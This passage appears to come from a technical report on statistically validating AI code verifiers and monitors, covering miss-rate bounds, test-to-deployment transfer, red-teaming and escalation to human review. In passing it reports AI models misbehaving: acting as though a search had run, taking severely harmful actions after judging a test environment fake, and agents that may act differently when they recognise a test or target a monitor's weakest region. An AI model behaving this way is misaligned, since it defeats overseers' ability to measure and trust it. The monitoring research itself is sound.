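Errors in the answer key matter more as the target gets stricter. If 3 of 300 planted changes do no harm and the verifier rightly passes them, it appears to miss 1% even if it catches every harmful one. A key that supports a 1% target needs an error rate well below 1%. Engineers can find many errors by re-examining every case on which the verifier and the key disagree. They should also re-examine a random sample of the cases on which the two agree, because the first check misses any error the two share.

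### A catch rate needs its false-alarm rate

Dong's largest study shows how little can be learned from a single figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs, and Dong kept those that passed visible tests. Dong then ran hidden tests, which found 110 of these programs defective, and used 150 of the correct ones alongside them. An auditor from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading produced a blocking objection. The auditor flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones.

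The 30% means nothing without the 16%, because an auditor that picked programs at random could also catch 30% of defects by flagging 30% of everything. The 16% is equally uninformative alone. It might be tolerable from an auditor that catches 95% of defects, but one that catches 16% is only guessing. Even the pair of figures depends on how Dong ran the test:

- **Number of readings.** A single reading caught only 10.7% of the defects.
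- **What counts as a flag.** A stronger Claude model caught about 4% of defects with a 3.3% false-alarm rate when only blocking objections counted, and 59% with a 34% false-alarm rate when any objection did. The GPT auditor caught far more than the Claude model under the first rule and far less under the second.
- **Instructions.** One added sentence, about looking for what the visible tests don't cover, raised the number of flags from 10 to 25 on a set of 56 defective programs. It may have raised false alarms as well.
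- **Choice of cases.** Every program had already passed the visible tests, so the easiest bugs were gone.
- **Clarity of the task.** Auditors from three model families never flagged 57 of the defective programs. Two models rated these afterwards and agreed that in 44 of them the written task never settled what the hidden tests required.

In the running example, if 100 of the 10,000 changes were harmful, these rates would produce about 1,600 flags. Only 30 of them would be correct, and the reviewers have time to check 500.

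### From the test to deployment

Transfer is the degree to which a result measured in tests holds in deployment. The safety case needs the miss rate on harmful changes the agent submits in deployment, but the tests measure it on stand-ins. These can differ from the real changes in their setting, in how the harm came about, and in whether the agent realised it was in a test.

Replaying real work reduces the difference in setting between tests and actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur once OpenAI released the model. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst, which was 21 times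 too low, was for GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

These predictions concern how often the checked system misbehaves, not how often a verifier misses it. The same grading model judged both the replays and the real traffic. If it couldn't recognise some kind of misbehaviour, it would have missed it in both, and the predictions would still have looked accurate.

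The company could replay its own work by giving the agent last quarter's tasks in a copy of the codebase from that time, then inserting faults into the results. Williams and colleagues tried a similar replay with coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using another model to imitate the responses of outside tools. A third model then tried to pick out the real session. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had the old code and records of past tool responses, and 11.6% of the time without them. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

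How a fault arose can affect whether reviewers catch it, even in the same setting. Mahmud compared two kinds of bug in the same 42 hardware designs. The 12 reviewing models missed 28 of 504 bugs (5.6%) that other models had made by mistake while writing code, and 9 of 504 (1.8%) that a program had inserted. Mahmud suggests this is because an inserted bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks right throughout. The company could make the same comparison between the agent's past mistakes and faults inserted into the same files. It can't do this for deliberate sabotage until it has real examples to compare with.

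An agent's awareness of being tested is harder to deal with. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs as tests. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide harm differently, so the changes it submits may be poor stand-ins for those it would submit in real use.

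Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the environment from that of the task by running ordinary tasks in a realistic imitation of a coding assistant. Models could barely distinguish these runs from real ones, with the best scoring 62% where guessing would give 50%. But the sabotage scenarios still looked like tests. This may be unavoidable, because models seldom get such high-stakes tasks in real use, so getting one is itself evidence of a test.

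Developers can at least check how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model does this in safety tests and in real traffic. It finds similar rates, except in tests where a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. That is reassuring, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic re-created its incidents in a simulation, two of its newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act on a real network.

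The verifier may also notice that a planted change looks artificial and examine it more closely than it would a real one. Hiding planted changes in live traffic, which a later section covers, makes this less likely.

### Searching for the worst case

Replaying ordinary work will seldom reveal rare failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million (the chance is about 10%). Replay is also a poor guide to how the verifier will perform against an agent that is looking for its weaknesses. Red-teaming and control evaluations instead search for the harmful cases most likely to get past the verifier. In the AISI test described earlier, the choice of attacks changed the same monitor's miss rate about a hundredfold. A safety case that allows for a scheming agent should assume at least the highest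 rate found.

When such a search succeeds, it provides strong evidence, because a single working attack refutes the claim that none exists. In October 2026, METR reported that within three weeks two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its verifier has a serious blind spot. If the red team would find such a blind spot nine times out of ten, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 9%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 47%. If nobody knows how good the team is, the company cannot calculate how far the chance falls. The safety case should therefore record who searched, for how long and with what access. The company can also test the red team by giving it a verifier with known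 weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

Even a skilled search may fail to trigger the behaviour. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it, and their scenarios would then reveal nothing.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how a search that misses some can mislead. Its first attempt covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later, much larger search found all four, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew about them when it began the larger search.

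## Measuring the miss rate, region by region

A verifier that misses one harmful change in 50 has a better-than-even chance of catching 30 in a row. So if the company plants 30 harmful changes and the verifier blocks them all, the author can claim only an upper bound on the miss rate, not a rate of zero. That bound depends on how many changes the verifier faced and how engineers chose them.

### What a test with no misses supports

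Let m be the verifier's true miss rate. It catches one harmful change with probability 1 − m, so if the results are independent, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of m that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest value left solves (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

m ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 changes the bound is 9.5%. For larger tests it is close to 3/n. Solving for n instead gives the number of harmful changes needed to support a target t:

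n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − t).

A target of 1% takes 299 harmful changes with none missed, and a target of 0.1% takes 2,995.

These bounds have 95% confidence, which means that a company that always used this method would set the bound too low at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular verifier misses less than 1%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

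If the verifier misses k harmful changes, the upper bound on its miss rate is the highest m at which k or fewer misses would still happen at least 5% of the time. To support a bound of 1%, the test needs 473 harmful changes if the verifier misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

The company should plan for a few misses, because even a good verifier often fails a test that allows none. A verifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. The company also can't respond to a single miss by adding 174 more changes and treating the test as if it had been planned with 473. That would give a verifier that misses 1% two ways to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The author has to fix the size of the test in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the results.

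The bound carries over to deployment only if the test cases are representative, with each kind of harmful change as common and as subtle as it is in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the same warning about conventional software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and added that nobody could convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. When engineers plant the changes, the assumption that the test cases are representative rests on engineering judgement, however exact the arithmetic is.

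The tests might not be independent either. Suppose engineers make 300 harmful changes from 30 templates, ten from each, and the verifier either catches all ten changes from a template or misses all ten. Catching all 300 is then only as much evidence as catching 30 independent changes, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

### An average can hide a gap

Suppose the verifier blocks all 299 planted changes, but only six of them spread the harm over several files. In use, such changes make up 20% of the harmful ones. The bound for each type is:

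- Several files: 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.
- One file: 1 − 0.05^(1/293) ≈ 1.0%.

Weighting these by their shares of harm gives an overall bound of

0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 39.3% ≈ 8.7%.

Quoting 1% for the whole test would understate the bound by a factor of nearly nine, even though the verifier made no mistakes.

Each 95% bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Adding them is also slightly pessimistic. The author could instead find the pairs of miss rates that would produce 299 clean results at least 5% of the time, and take the pair with the highest overall rate. That gives 7.9% with the full 95% confidence, still far above the target. If the test had included no multi-file changes, the bound on their miss rate would be 100%, and the calculation would reduce to the earlier one with the outside share.

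A representative sample would have contained about 60 multi-file changes. The overall bound of 1% would then be correct, but the bound for multi-file changes alone would be 4.9%. The overall bound would therefore hold only while the agent kept the same mix of changes.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found gaps like this in language models that choose the better of two answers. One model passed both of the study's overall thresholds on 485 items. But under the stricter of two sets of grading instructions, it picked the reference answer on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

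Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. Usami and colleagues gave an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, pairs of identical answers, where the right verdict is a tie. It declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text and in none of the 80 trials with blank answers. The pooled error rate of 67% doesn't describe its performance on either kind of input. The 80 blank trials also repeated two prompts, so they are closer to two independent tests than to 80.

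### Dividing a fixed number of tests

Suppose the company can afford 900 planted changes, and the verifier catches all of them. The bounds depend on how engineers divided the changes between the two types:

| Single-file tests | Multi-file tests | Single-file bound | Multi-file bound | Overall bound, if 20% of harm is multi-file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 180 | 0.42% | 1.65% | 0.33% |
| 600 | 300 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 0.40% |
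| 450 | 450 | 0.66% | 0.66% | 0.53% |

The overall bound can be lower than both of the others because all 900 results bear on it.

Dividing the tests in proportion to harm gives the best overall bound and suits an agent whose mix of mistakes stays steady. If the agent might choose where to act, an equal split is more suitable, because the agent could put all its harm into the type with the weaker bound. The split of 600 and 300 is a reasonable compromise because it keeps every bound below 1%. Whatever the split, the overall bound depends on the 20% figure, which needs its own evidence.

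Engineers should run extra tests on any type where they expect misses, since each miss raises the number of tests required. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) confirms that oversampling a suspect group doesn't invalidate the overall bound, provided each group is weighted by its true share. For a rare type, it may be easier to remove the agent's permission to make such changes, or to have the verifier decline them, which calls for a different kind of guarantee (covered in the next section).

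With more regions, the number of tests depends on how the company will use the results. Suppose there are ten regions, each with a target miss rate of 1%. If the company deploys the agent only if all ten pass, 299 clean tests in each are enough. A bad region, one with a miss rate above 1%, has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the company has at most a 5% chance of deploying with a bad region among the ten. If the company instead deploys in whichever regions pass, as many as ten bad regions could each pass by luck. To keep the chance of deploying in any bad region to 5%, each region then needs 528 clean tests.

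Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a way to avoid that problem, which they use for successively narrower versions of a detector. The company would list the regions in a fixed order before testing, run 299 tests on each in turn, and stop at the first failure. It could then have 95% confidence in its claims about all the regions that passed, taken together. But an early failure would prevent any claim about the regions further down the list.

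### Regions drawn after the results

An author who draws the regions after seeing the results can make almost any verifier look good. Suppose a verifier misses 5% of harmful changes of every kind, and engineers test it on 300 harmful changes in 30 groups of ten. Each group has about a 60% chance of containing no misses (0.95¹⁰), so on average 18 groups will be clean. If the author then declares those 18 to be the competence region, they can report 180 harmful changes with none missed and an upper bound of 1.65% on the miss rate, even though the true rate there is still 5%.

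This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer might read the misses, notice that most involve database code, and sensibly exclude database code from the region. The mistake is to calculate the bound for the smaller region from the same results.

Every guarantee that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove requires whoever runs the test to fix what it will certify, and how, before seeing any of the right answers. Even learning that the verifier failed counts as seeing the results, because engineers may change the verifier in response. The company can still use old results to redraw regions or rewrite the verifier's instructions, but it needs fresh cases to test the new version. Engineers should therefore divide the planted changes into two sets at the start and keep one unopened.

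### Correcting an estimate made with an imperfect verifier

The company also needs to know how many harmful changes the agent submits, since the required miss rate depends on that number. Because 10,000 changes are too many for people to check, the company can have the verifier count the harmful ones, then correct that count using the verifier's known error rates.

Let h be the share of changes that are harmful, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. The verifier blocks a share f of all changes, made up of the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake:

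f = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)a, so h = (f − a) / (1 − m − a).

In the first section's table, the verifier blocked 288 of 10,000 changes, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. That gives h = (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, or 100 harmful changes, which is the right answer. With slightly different error rates, the same 288 blocks lead to very different estimates:

| Assumed miss rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated harmful changes |
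|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 100 |
| 20% | 2% | 113 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 156 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 43 |

Doubling the miss rate barely affects the answer, but shifting the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point changes it by about half. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely takes roughly 3,000 changes known to be harmless. If people examine every blocked change, as the company's reviewers do, they can count the false alarms directly instead. The correction is more useful where the verifier flags too many cases for people to read.

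*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves on this formula when few human labels are available. The method starts with a small set of outputs that both people and an AI judge have labelled, and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. It then looks for the failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate that make all these labels most probable. The catch rate and false-alarm rate have to stay within limits calculated from the small set, normally the range that has a 75% chance of containing the true value. These limits stop the estimate from drifting to implausible values.

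On tests that included toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that allowed the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Shen and colleagues also prove that fixing the judge's rates at wrong values causes a bias that remains however many outputs the judge labels. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from the false-alarm rate, as in the table above.

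The method has two drawbacks for a safety case. It produces a best estimate of the number of harmful changes, but a safety case requires an upper bound. It also needs human labels on outputs like those in use. If the company measured the verifier's catch rate on crude planted changes, the correction would assume that the verifier catches real harmful changes equally often.

### Auditing what the verifier passed

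A company can also estimate the verifier's misses from live traffic, without planting anything. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study this problem for any filter that decides which items people will see, such as a search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. They prove that labels on the flagged items can't put an upper limit on the number of misses. Even if every item the filter passed over were relevant, the flagged items and their labels would look exactly the same. To estimate the misses, someone has to sample the items that the filter passed over.

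In the running example, reviewers examine all 288 blocked changes and find 90 harmful ones. They have time for 212 of the 9,712 changes that the verifier passed. Suppose they pick these at random and find nothing harmful. If M harmful changes got through, the chance of this result is roughly

(1 − 212/9,712)^M.

The exact calculation, which allows for the fact that reviewers never draw the same change twice, keeps this chance at 5% or more for any M up to 134. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the verifier missed at most 134 harmful changes. It caught 90, so the bound on its miss rate is

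134 / (134 + 90) ≈ 60%.

The example actually has 10 misses and a miss rate of 10%, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. To support a miss rate of 1%, reviewers would have to rule out even one missed change, because one miss alongside 90 catches is already 1.1%. They would have to examine about 9,200 of the passed changes to do so. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing which items to examine can do much better while remaining valid for every possible pattern of misses.

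These audits work better when what they look for is common. In one example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers find no relevant sentences in a sample of 300 unflagged ones, and they find 100 in a sample of 500 flagged ones. This is enough to show that the filter catches at least 85% of the relevant sentences. Harmful code changes are much rarer, so a company will usually learn more about its verifier's miss rate from 299 planted changes than from 299 live ones. A live audit still has the advantage of using real changes, and finding even one harmful change that the verifier passed would be a serious warning.

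This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful change they review. If they recognise at least 80% of harmful changes, the company has to divide the bound on missed changes by 0.8, which raises it to about 170.

### Why testing can't show very low rates

If the safety case gave no credit for the robots' physical limits, RobotCorp's checks would have to catch 99.9975% of sabotage attempts. Showing this would take about 120,000 planted attacks with none missed, according to the zero-miss formula. With credit for the physical limits, the checks would have to catch 99.75%, and showing that would take 1,197 planted attacks with none missed.

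Aircraft software faces the same problem on a larger scale, as Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of a billion hours showed. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examines a possible shortcut: fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. The target was one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six faults. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. They add that any repair may introduce a new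 fault. Retraining an AI verifier carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues found that training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour made it worse at catching another.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for a code verifier than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough. The company could run thousands of planted changes through its verifier in a day, but writing those changes is difficult. At one hour each, an engineer would need about 60 years to write 120,000 distinct attacks, and a few wrong labels would spoil the result. An AI could write the attacks faster, but then the test would cover only the attacks that AI could devise.

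### Adding evidence from before the test

Tests alone can't support very low rates, so the remaining support has to come from what engineers knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that if engineers want to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, they must essentially believe this before testing starts.

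In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible miss rate before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results. Few people could justify such detailed beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor might state only a confidence c that the system meets a strict engineering goal g. The method then uses the set of detailed beliefs that is least favourable to the system while still consistent with that statement.

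For a test of n cases with no misses and a target of t, the least favourable beliefs have a simple form. With probability c, the verifier only just meets the goal, so its miss rate is g. Otherwise its miss rate is barely above t, which makes it unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell apart from an acceptable one. The confidence that the miss rate is at most t is then at least

c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − t)ⁿ].

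With a target of 1% and a goal of 0.1%, reaching 95% takes the following number of clean tests:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Unlike the 299 from the zero-miss formula, these numbers let the author state directly how likely this verifier is to meet the target. They also show how much prior confidence affects the result, so the author has to explain where that confidence came from.

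A record of good earlier versions is one possible source of confidence in a new verifier. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful verifiers would therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth, if it is similar enough to count as the same kind of product. But a verifier counts as successful only if it met the goal of 0.1%, and showing that takes 2,995 clean tests per verifier. The company can therefore reduce testing on the ninth only after fully testing the first eight.

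Earlier tests of the same verifier can also help after the company changes its agent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with the equivalent problem for self-driving vehicles that move to a new area, where developers tend either to reuse all the old evidence or to discard it. The paper combines new evidence with a reduced amount of the old. In the simplest version, the company might count 600 clean tests against the old agent as 150. Starting from 50% confidence, it would then need 176 new tests instead of 326. The safety case has to defend the size of this discount, which is a judgement about how similar the two agents are.

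The word "conservative" can suggest more safety than the method provides. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that an assessment is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The beliefs that are least favourable for one claim, such as a limit on the miss rate, may not be least favourable for another, such as the chance of no misses next quarter, so each claim needs its own calculation.

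The result also depends on the statistical model. When Salako and Zhao allowed for test results that might depend on one another, they found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing. Beyond some point, further failure-free tests reduce the confidence the assessor can justify, because a system that fails in clusters also produces long runs without failures between them.

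Poor records can also undermine the calculation. In the first section's table, the verifier gave 208 wrong verdicts, of which 10 were misses and 198 were false alarms. From a log that recorded only the total, an assessor could not tell whether there were 10 misses or 198. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied such records for a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. They found that even assessors who try to use the records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

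The method also cannot make up for missing tests. If the company has no results for a kind of change, n is zero and the formula returns the confidence the assessor started with.

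## Letting the verifier decline cases it cannot judge

Where the company can't run enough tests, it can let the verifier decline to give a verdict and send the change to a person or to a slower, stronger check. This is escalation, and researchers call the general method selective prediction. The safety case then depends on fewer of the verifier's verdicts, but it is stronger only if the verifier declines the changes it cannot judge and the person or check that receives them judges them well.

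### From a confidence score to a decision

The verifier gives each verdict a confidence score. Engineers set a threshold by running the verifier on cases with known answers. In use, the verifier keeps verdicts that score above the threshold and escalates the other cases.

In the running example, people already look at every blocked change, so the score that matters is the verifier's confidence that a change is harmless. Suppose engineers try three thresholds on 299 planted harmful changes and on last quarter's 10,000 ordinary ones:

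| Confidence needed to pass a change | Ordinary changes sent to people | Planted harmful changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 12 |
| 80% | 800 | 3 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 0 |

A stricter threshold lets less harm through but creates more work. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this trade-off in terms of coverage (the share of cases the system decides) and selective risk (its error rate on those cases).

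*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of letting a model decline cases to work by Chow and others around 1970. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of declining. If a missed harmful change costs the company $1 million and a review costs $100, the verifier should pass a change only when the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000.

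Chow assumed that the system has the exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, and cites evidence that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. To check that a verifier is right 99.99% of the time when it reports 99.99% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 labelled cases with no errors. Newer methods therefore use the score only to rank cases, and measure the verifier's error rate above each threshold on labelled data. *Learn then Test* (2021) did this for an image classifier, using an exact binomial bound like the one in the previous section.

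### Guarantees for AI judges

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the method to language models that judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The model first judges the answer without searching the web. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it abstains. The aim is 95% confidence that the error rate among the verdicts it gives is below a chosen target.

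They tested four judges on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, repeatedly using half the questions to set the thresholds and half to check them. The average error rate stayed within the target throughout. With a target of 20%, web search raised the share of questions that one judge could decide on one benchmark from 7% to 82%. With a target of 5%, the largest share any judge could decide in the main experiments was 21%, and on the harder benchmarks the judges could decide almost no questions. A safety case that needs an error rate of 1% would have to meet a much stricter target.

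Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also has a gap. The binomial bound holds for thresholds fixed in advance, but their main experiments searched many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that decided the most cases. With a 10% target, correcting for that search reduced the share of cases decided from 63% to 1% on one benchmark and from 87% to zero on another. They consider this correction far too pessimistic, and their uncorrected thresholds did work in the tests. Safety case writers can avoid the problem by listing a few thresholds beforehand, testing the strictest first and stopping at the first failure.

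Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, use that procedure for a judge that has to pick the response people would prefer from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. It depends on confident verdicts being wrong less often, and they found that this relationship weakens as the number of candidates grows. Their solution has two stages:

1. The judge ranks the candidates and keeps a shortlist, long enough to contain the preferred response at least 90% of the time.
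2. The judge picks one response from the shortlist if its lead over the others is large enough, and otherwise abstains. Labelled cases set the required lead so that, when the shortlist does contain the preferred response, the pick is right at least 90% of the time.

Together, the two stages set a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement with people on the cases the judge decides. With ten candidates, the strongest judge agreed with people only 54–60% of the time when it had to decide every case. With the two stages, it decided 64–72% of cases and met the 81% target in at least 95% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A one-stage version met the target in 72–79% of splits.

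Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. The 81% figure also assumes that the shortlist doesn't become less reliable as the judge's lead grows. The experiments support this, but nobody has proved it. A code verifier chooses between only two verdicts, so it may not need a shortlist. It could benefit more from the paper's cascades, in which a small model decides the easy cases and passes the rest to larger ones. One cascade of three models decided 78% of cases, and its largest model made only about a quarter of those decisions. Used alone, the largest model decided 64% of cases.

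### A separate model that predicts errors

Besides the verifier's own confidence, the score can come from a separate model that predicts how reliable the verifier will be. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, train such a model for each of ten AI judges. It uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. For each case, their system, Jury-on-Demand, picks the judges it expects to be most reliable and weights their scores by expected reliability.

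In one task, the judges rated whether an answer was supported by its sources. The system's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. It did worse on long and complex answers, but the predicted reliability of its chosen judges also tended to be lower when it failed. This might help with escalation, because a company could send cases with low predicted reliability to people.

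The approach does not guarantee an error rate, and the predictors generalized only partly to new subject areas. Engineers could add a guarantee by using the prediction as the confidence score and setting a threshold on fresh labelled cases. Badshah and colleagues did something similar with a model trained to predict their judge's errors. It raised the share of questions decided from 4% to 44% on one benchmark with a 10% error target, and from zero to 71% on another with a 5% target.

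The difficulty with a code verifier is finding enough of its errors to train a model on. If the verifier misses 1% of harmful changes, engineers would have to plant about 10,000 to collect 100 misses. They could collect false alarms much more easily, but a model trained mainly on those would learn little about misses.

### The trap when harm is rare

Suppose the verifier decides 8,000 changes and the company has a guarantee that at most 1% of those verdicts are wrong. That allows 80 errors. If only 10 of the quarter's changes are harmful, a program that passed every change without reading it would make at most 10 errors, or 0.125%, so it would satisfy the guarantee without catching any harmful changes.

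A formula in Kotte (2026), *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, leads to the same result. Let μ be a system's error rate when it answers everything, and α the highest error rate allowed among the answers it gives. Even if it declines only cases it would have got wrong, it must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must decline at least 15.6% to reach a 10% target. For the program that passes everything, μ is 0.1% and α is 1%, so the formula is negative and the program never has to decline. Kotte recommends checking whether μ is already below α before doing anything else. When harm is rare, that check succeeds for a useless verifier.

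The company could try to avoid this problem by setting a stricter target. To keep the expected number of misses to 0.1 in 8,000 verdicts, it would need an error rate of 1 in 80,000. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 240,000 labelled verdicts with no errors, and nearly all of them would be on harmless changes, which provide no evidence about misses.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting the error rate separately for each class and declining as few cases as possible within those limits. Here the classes are harmful and harmless changes. The safety case needs the limit on errors for harmful changes. The limit for harmless changes matters if the verifier can reject a change without human review.

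### Setting the threshold on harmful cases

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, show how to set such a limit. Their system looks for citations in AI-written literature reviews that don't support the claims attached to them. Translated to code, the method is as follows. Engineers run the verifier on n harmful changes and sort them by how confident it was that each was harmless. To miss at most a share α, they set the threshold at the score in position

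k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the lowest, and escalate everything at or below it.

With α = 1% and n = 99, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest score among the planted changes. If the next harmful change comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The verifier passes it only if it scores above all 99 planted changes, which has a 1% chance.

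That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 changes the engineers might have planted. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this guarantee from a stronger one that holds for all but a small share of such sets. With 99 changes, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the company's threshold has a miss rate above 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 harmful changes, the same number as in an ordinary test with no misses. A safety case for one verifier should use the stronger guarantee.

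The company can estimate how many reviews it will have to pay for without labelling any changes as harmless. Almost all ordinary changes are harmless, so it can run the verifier on last quarter's work and count how many fall below the threshold.

The guarantee holds even if the score is worthless, but the verifier would then escalate nearly every case. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as its score. In their tests, a detector trained for the task caught almost all harmful outputs, while a general-purpose detector, tested on a different dataset, caught less than 80%.

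A more serious weakness is that the planted changes may be too easy. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of bad citations when each pointed to an unrelated passage from the same paper. On harder cases, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim, the same threshold caught only 37%. Resetting the threshold on hard cases restored the guarantee but sent more citations to reviewers. A threshold based on crude planted changes could fail in the same way.

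### What escalation costs

With the 95% threshold in the earlier table, 20% of changes go to people. That is 2,000 a quarter, four times as many as the reviewers have time for. Small errors in the estimate matter too. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose false-alarm rate turns out to be 1.5% instead of 1%, so analysts must read 750 legitimate emails a day instead of 500.

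Escalated changes still need someone to judge them correctly. Suppose 4 of the quarter's 10 harmful changes are among the 2,000, and people miss 10% of the harmful changes they review. The verifier decides the other 6 and misses 1% of them. The expected number of harmful changes that get through is

4 × 10% + 6 × 1% = 0.46,

more than four times the tolerated 0.1. People account for 0.40 of that, so even a perfect verifier would leave the company far above its target. To meet the target, people could miss at most 1% of the harmful changes they receive.

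Human reviewers probably receive a disproportionate share of the harmful changes. On datasets where one class was rare, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found that most methods declined a disproportionate number of cases from that class. This is desirable if reviewers are better than the verifier at those cases. If reviewers miss 10% of the harmful changes they see and the verifier would have missed half of the 4 escalated ones, escalation reduces expected misses from 2.06 to 0.46. If the verifier would have missed only 5% of them, escalation increases expected misses. The company therefore has to measure its reviewers on escalated changes, using planted ones, just as it measures the verifier.

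The 10% miss rate might also rise under the workload. Reviewers with time for 500 changes would have to review 2,000, with a quarter of the usual time for each, and only one in 500 changes would be harmful. A second reviewer for each change could lower the miss rate to 1% if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but that would take 4,000 reviews.

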